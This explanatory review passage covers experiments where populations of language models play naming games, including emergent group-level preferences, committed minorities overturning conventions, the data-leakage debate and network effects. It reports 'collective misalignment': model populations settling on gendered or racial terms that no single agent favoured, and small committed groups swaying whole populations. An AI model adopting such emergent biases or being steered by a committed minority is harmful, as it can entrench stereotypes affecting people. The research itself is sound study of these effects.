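In each game, two randomly chosen agents simultaneously pick one of the same ten letters. The prompt describes a 100-round partnership game between Player 1 and Player 2. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same letter and lose 50 if they do not, and each wants as many points as possible. The agent also sees its last five games, with both players' choices and payoffs, and must say which letter Player 1 should pick. The prompt does not mention a population or a change of partners. The letters are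 shuffled every time so that their order cannot favour one of them. Private codes cannot succeed here as they can in referential games, because the agents are rewarded only if they both say the same thing.

The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Populations of all four settled on a single letter, although no agent had any information about the population. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents agreed after about as many games per agent as smaller populations. This fits the theory, because a larger population has no more names to eliminate when the pool of names is fixed. The small networks of Toquebiau and colleagues also agreed in populations of 1,000, but each network needed far more games.

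### A preference that appears only in groups

If the letters are interchangeable, each should win equally often. Some won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. To find out why, the researchers reduced the pool to Q and M:

| Model | Single agents choosing M with no history (%) | Populations settling on M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8 | 40 |
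| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2 | 26 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1 | 36 |

None of the first-column figures differs significantly from 50 per cent. The results for the Llama models could not be luck, but the result for Claude could be, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

The bias comes from how agents respond to their histories. After a success, Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and after a failure it switched to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time. If agents always did this, the population would never agree, because an agent that said Q and one that said M would swap letters and leave the totals unchanged. Agreement therefore depends on what agents do after longer histories, and here Llama 3.1 favoured M. An agent that had said M to a partner that said Q, and then Q to a partner that said M, chose M next 85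 per cent of the time. With the letters exchanged, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third game, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time overall, and they chose it still more often as it became more common in their memories.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that bias can emerge in a population of unbiased agents, but the agents are unbiased only when their memories are empty. A single agent already prefers M after certain histories, so testing one model with those histories could reveal the preference. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, does not seem to be the cause. A version of Llama 3.1 without it showed no initial preference between two random strings but favoured one 63 per cent of the time in the second game.

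### Overturning an established name

The researchers then gave every agent a memory full of one letter and added committed agents, who always said the other. These are the smallest shares of committed agents that won over the whole population:

| Model | To overturn M (%) | To overturn Q (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 42 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | 21 |
| Llama 2 | 67 | 46 |

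Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold for a committed minority to change the group's choice was 25 per cent, and theoretical estimates range from 10 to 40 per cent. The figures for language models are rough, because each comes from ten runs or fewer. For every model except Llama 3, the change also had to happen within a fixed time, so smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time.

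The wide variation between models also appears in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). A minority of 20 per cent was enough to change the convention with two models, while five needed 30 per cent or more. With two others no minority tested was large enough, and another two never formed a convention. A threshold measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the threshold for another.

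### Do the models already know the experiment?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first is that the simulation code cuts an agent's list of names down to the matching one after a successful match, which makes later matches more likely by construction. The second is that the models' training data probably include research on coordination games, so the models may be reproducing published results.

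To test the second objection, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what they recognised. Most identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the whole group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg think that disguising the names would not help, because models could still recognise the game from its structure. They suggest testing models on an entirely new game, but researchers would also have to be able to learn something about people from it.

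Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that trimming is a standard part of the naming game. Trimming explains how a pair agrees, but they ask how pairs that agree on different names end up with the same one. They also asked the models whether they faced one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. With one partner, the best strategy is to keep the first name that works. If agents in a population did this rigidly, different pairs would keep different names. They add that a model following a script about convergence would have ignored the committed minorities, and that the favoured letter depends on the model.

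The swapping of letters after a failure supports the reply, because the strategy the models recommend would not produce agreement even if they followed it perfectly. General habits from training, such as copying a partner after a failure, could still explain much of the agreement. Leakage more plausibly explains why populations agree than which letter they agree on, since earlier research gives no reason for Llama populations to prefer M.

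### Larger groups become predictable

Querying a language model for every choice is too slow for very large populations. Instead, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded a model's word probabilities for every possible memory. With two words, each remembered game has four possible outcomes, so a full memory of five games has 4^5 = 1,024 possible states. Simulated agents then chose words at random according to these probabilities. In smaller populations, their behaviour closely matched that of agents running the actual model.

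The researchers used eleven pairs of words, many related to gender, race or age, and four models: Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The word a population settled on sometimes depended on the model. Populations of QwQ and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents had nearly identical preferences.

Larger populations settled on their favoured word more often, and large enough ones did so in every run. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending in "African" was 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent at four increasing population sizes. The population size needed for every run to end the same way ranged from two agents (Llama, "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ, "Black" and "White"). A population can also reverse its members' initial preference. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but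 populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay".

A few lucky early matches can decide which name a small population settles on, but in a large population this luck averages out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the name. A population already using the name that this bias disfavors would often keep it, but a large population that starts with empty memories never settles on it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) therefore argues that whether such an agreement counts as a norm can depend on population size. For Lewis, a convention could have been otherwise, so it is doubtful that a name that wins in every run is a convention.

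One advantage of predictability is that two large populations of the same model would usually settle on the same word without ever meeting. Their members would therefore pass a new-partner test, unlike members of separate populations that invent arbitrary symbols.

This certainty has limits, since large Llama populations never agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more". The result also rests on the assumption that any agent can meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks. When each agent had only four partners, agreement took up to 12 times as long. With GPT-4o, "she" won over "he" in every fully connected population of 5,000 or more, but "he" won in all the four-partner networks of 100,000. Such reversals occurred for only two of the 42 combinations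 of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

Network structure mattered more when a committed minority tried to overturn a name. In the most uneven network, the median minority needed was 3 per cent of the group if its members had the most connections, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they had the fewest connections.

All these populations consist of copies of one model. According to *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), when different models play together, the population adopts the name chosen by the stronger model. Language models tend to repeat whichever name is most common in their memories, and larger models do this more consistently, so they lead the rest of the population to adopt their choice.

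### Reshaping a language in pairs and chains

Experiments with single names cannot show whether larger populations of language models develop more systematic languages. Research on structure has mostly used pairs. In *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024), two copies of Llama 3 learned random words such as "watopo" for pictures described in text. Each picture had one of three shapes in one of three colours and appeared once, twice or three times, which makes 27 combinations. The agents saw 15 of them. Each agent's vocabulary was a list in its prompt, and the game changed the language by changing the list:

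1. The speaker sees its list without the entry for the current picture, so it has to infer a word from the others.
2. It produces a word, which replaces the old entry in its list.
3. The listener picks one of four pictures, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time.

The agents succeeded about 70 per cent of the time in the first round and 75 per cent by the last, and their words became more systematic. In the most structured language, "pepi" meant two, "pitite" meant three, and "ginu" marked the second shape. Colour was largely unmarked, so "ginupepi" meant two of that shape in any colour. On average, only 62 per cent of an agent's words for the 27 combinations were different from one another. The words also grew longer with use, whereas people tend to shorten theirs.

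The researchers then passed languages down six chains of eight generations. Each new pair learned part of the vocabulary of the previous pair's more structured agent. After one generation the languages were much easier to reproduce, but success did not improve, and the share of distinct words fell from 71 to 52 per cent. The researchers attribute the ambiguity partly to memory, because a language model can keep the whole vocabulary in its prompt and so is not forced to find a code that is both compact and precise.

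Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, ran the same game with 15 pairs of people and 15 pairs of one person and one model. Pairs of people improved from 52 to 80 per cent. Mixed pairs reached only about 66 per cent, but their languages were more like people's than models', with shorter and more varied words. The model apparently adapted to the person more than the person adapted to it. Nine of the 15 people in mixed pairs believed their partner was human.

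In these games, an agent's written notes can replace the weight updates used in trained networks. *From Signals to Structure* compares several kinds of memory in a pair of GPT-5.4 mini agents, which had 200 rounds to develop a code for eight objects. Agents that could see only their last 20 games did best with a moderate number of possible messages and worse with many. Agents that also kept a private notebook reached 87 per cent success with 25 possible messages, where chance is 25 per cent. With exactly eight messages, one for each object, results were unreliable. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) instead adapts the agents by improving their prompts.

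### Group size and invented words

Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) varied group size in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*. Their agents, which combined a fixed image-recognition network, a private memory and a language model with 20 billion parameters, invented words for artificial images of alien creatures, rocks and objects. Two agents with three images needed 16 games on average to reach 95 per cent consensus, while twenty agents with ten images needed 4,572. Each agent played about five games per image in the first case and 46 in the second. Every group size reached consensus, usually with one word per image, so larger groups took longer to reach much the same result. The researchers did not measure whether similar images got similar words.

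Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that having more partners might act as a kind of memory limit, as larger groups may do for people. Language models are well suited to testing this because an experimenter can shorten an agent's memory by shortening its prompt, without shrinking the network.
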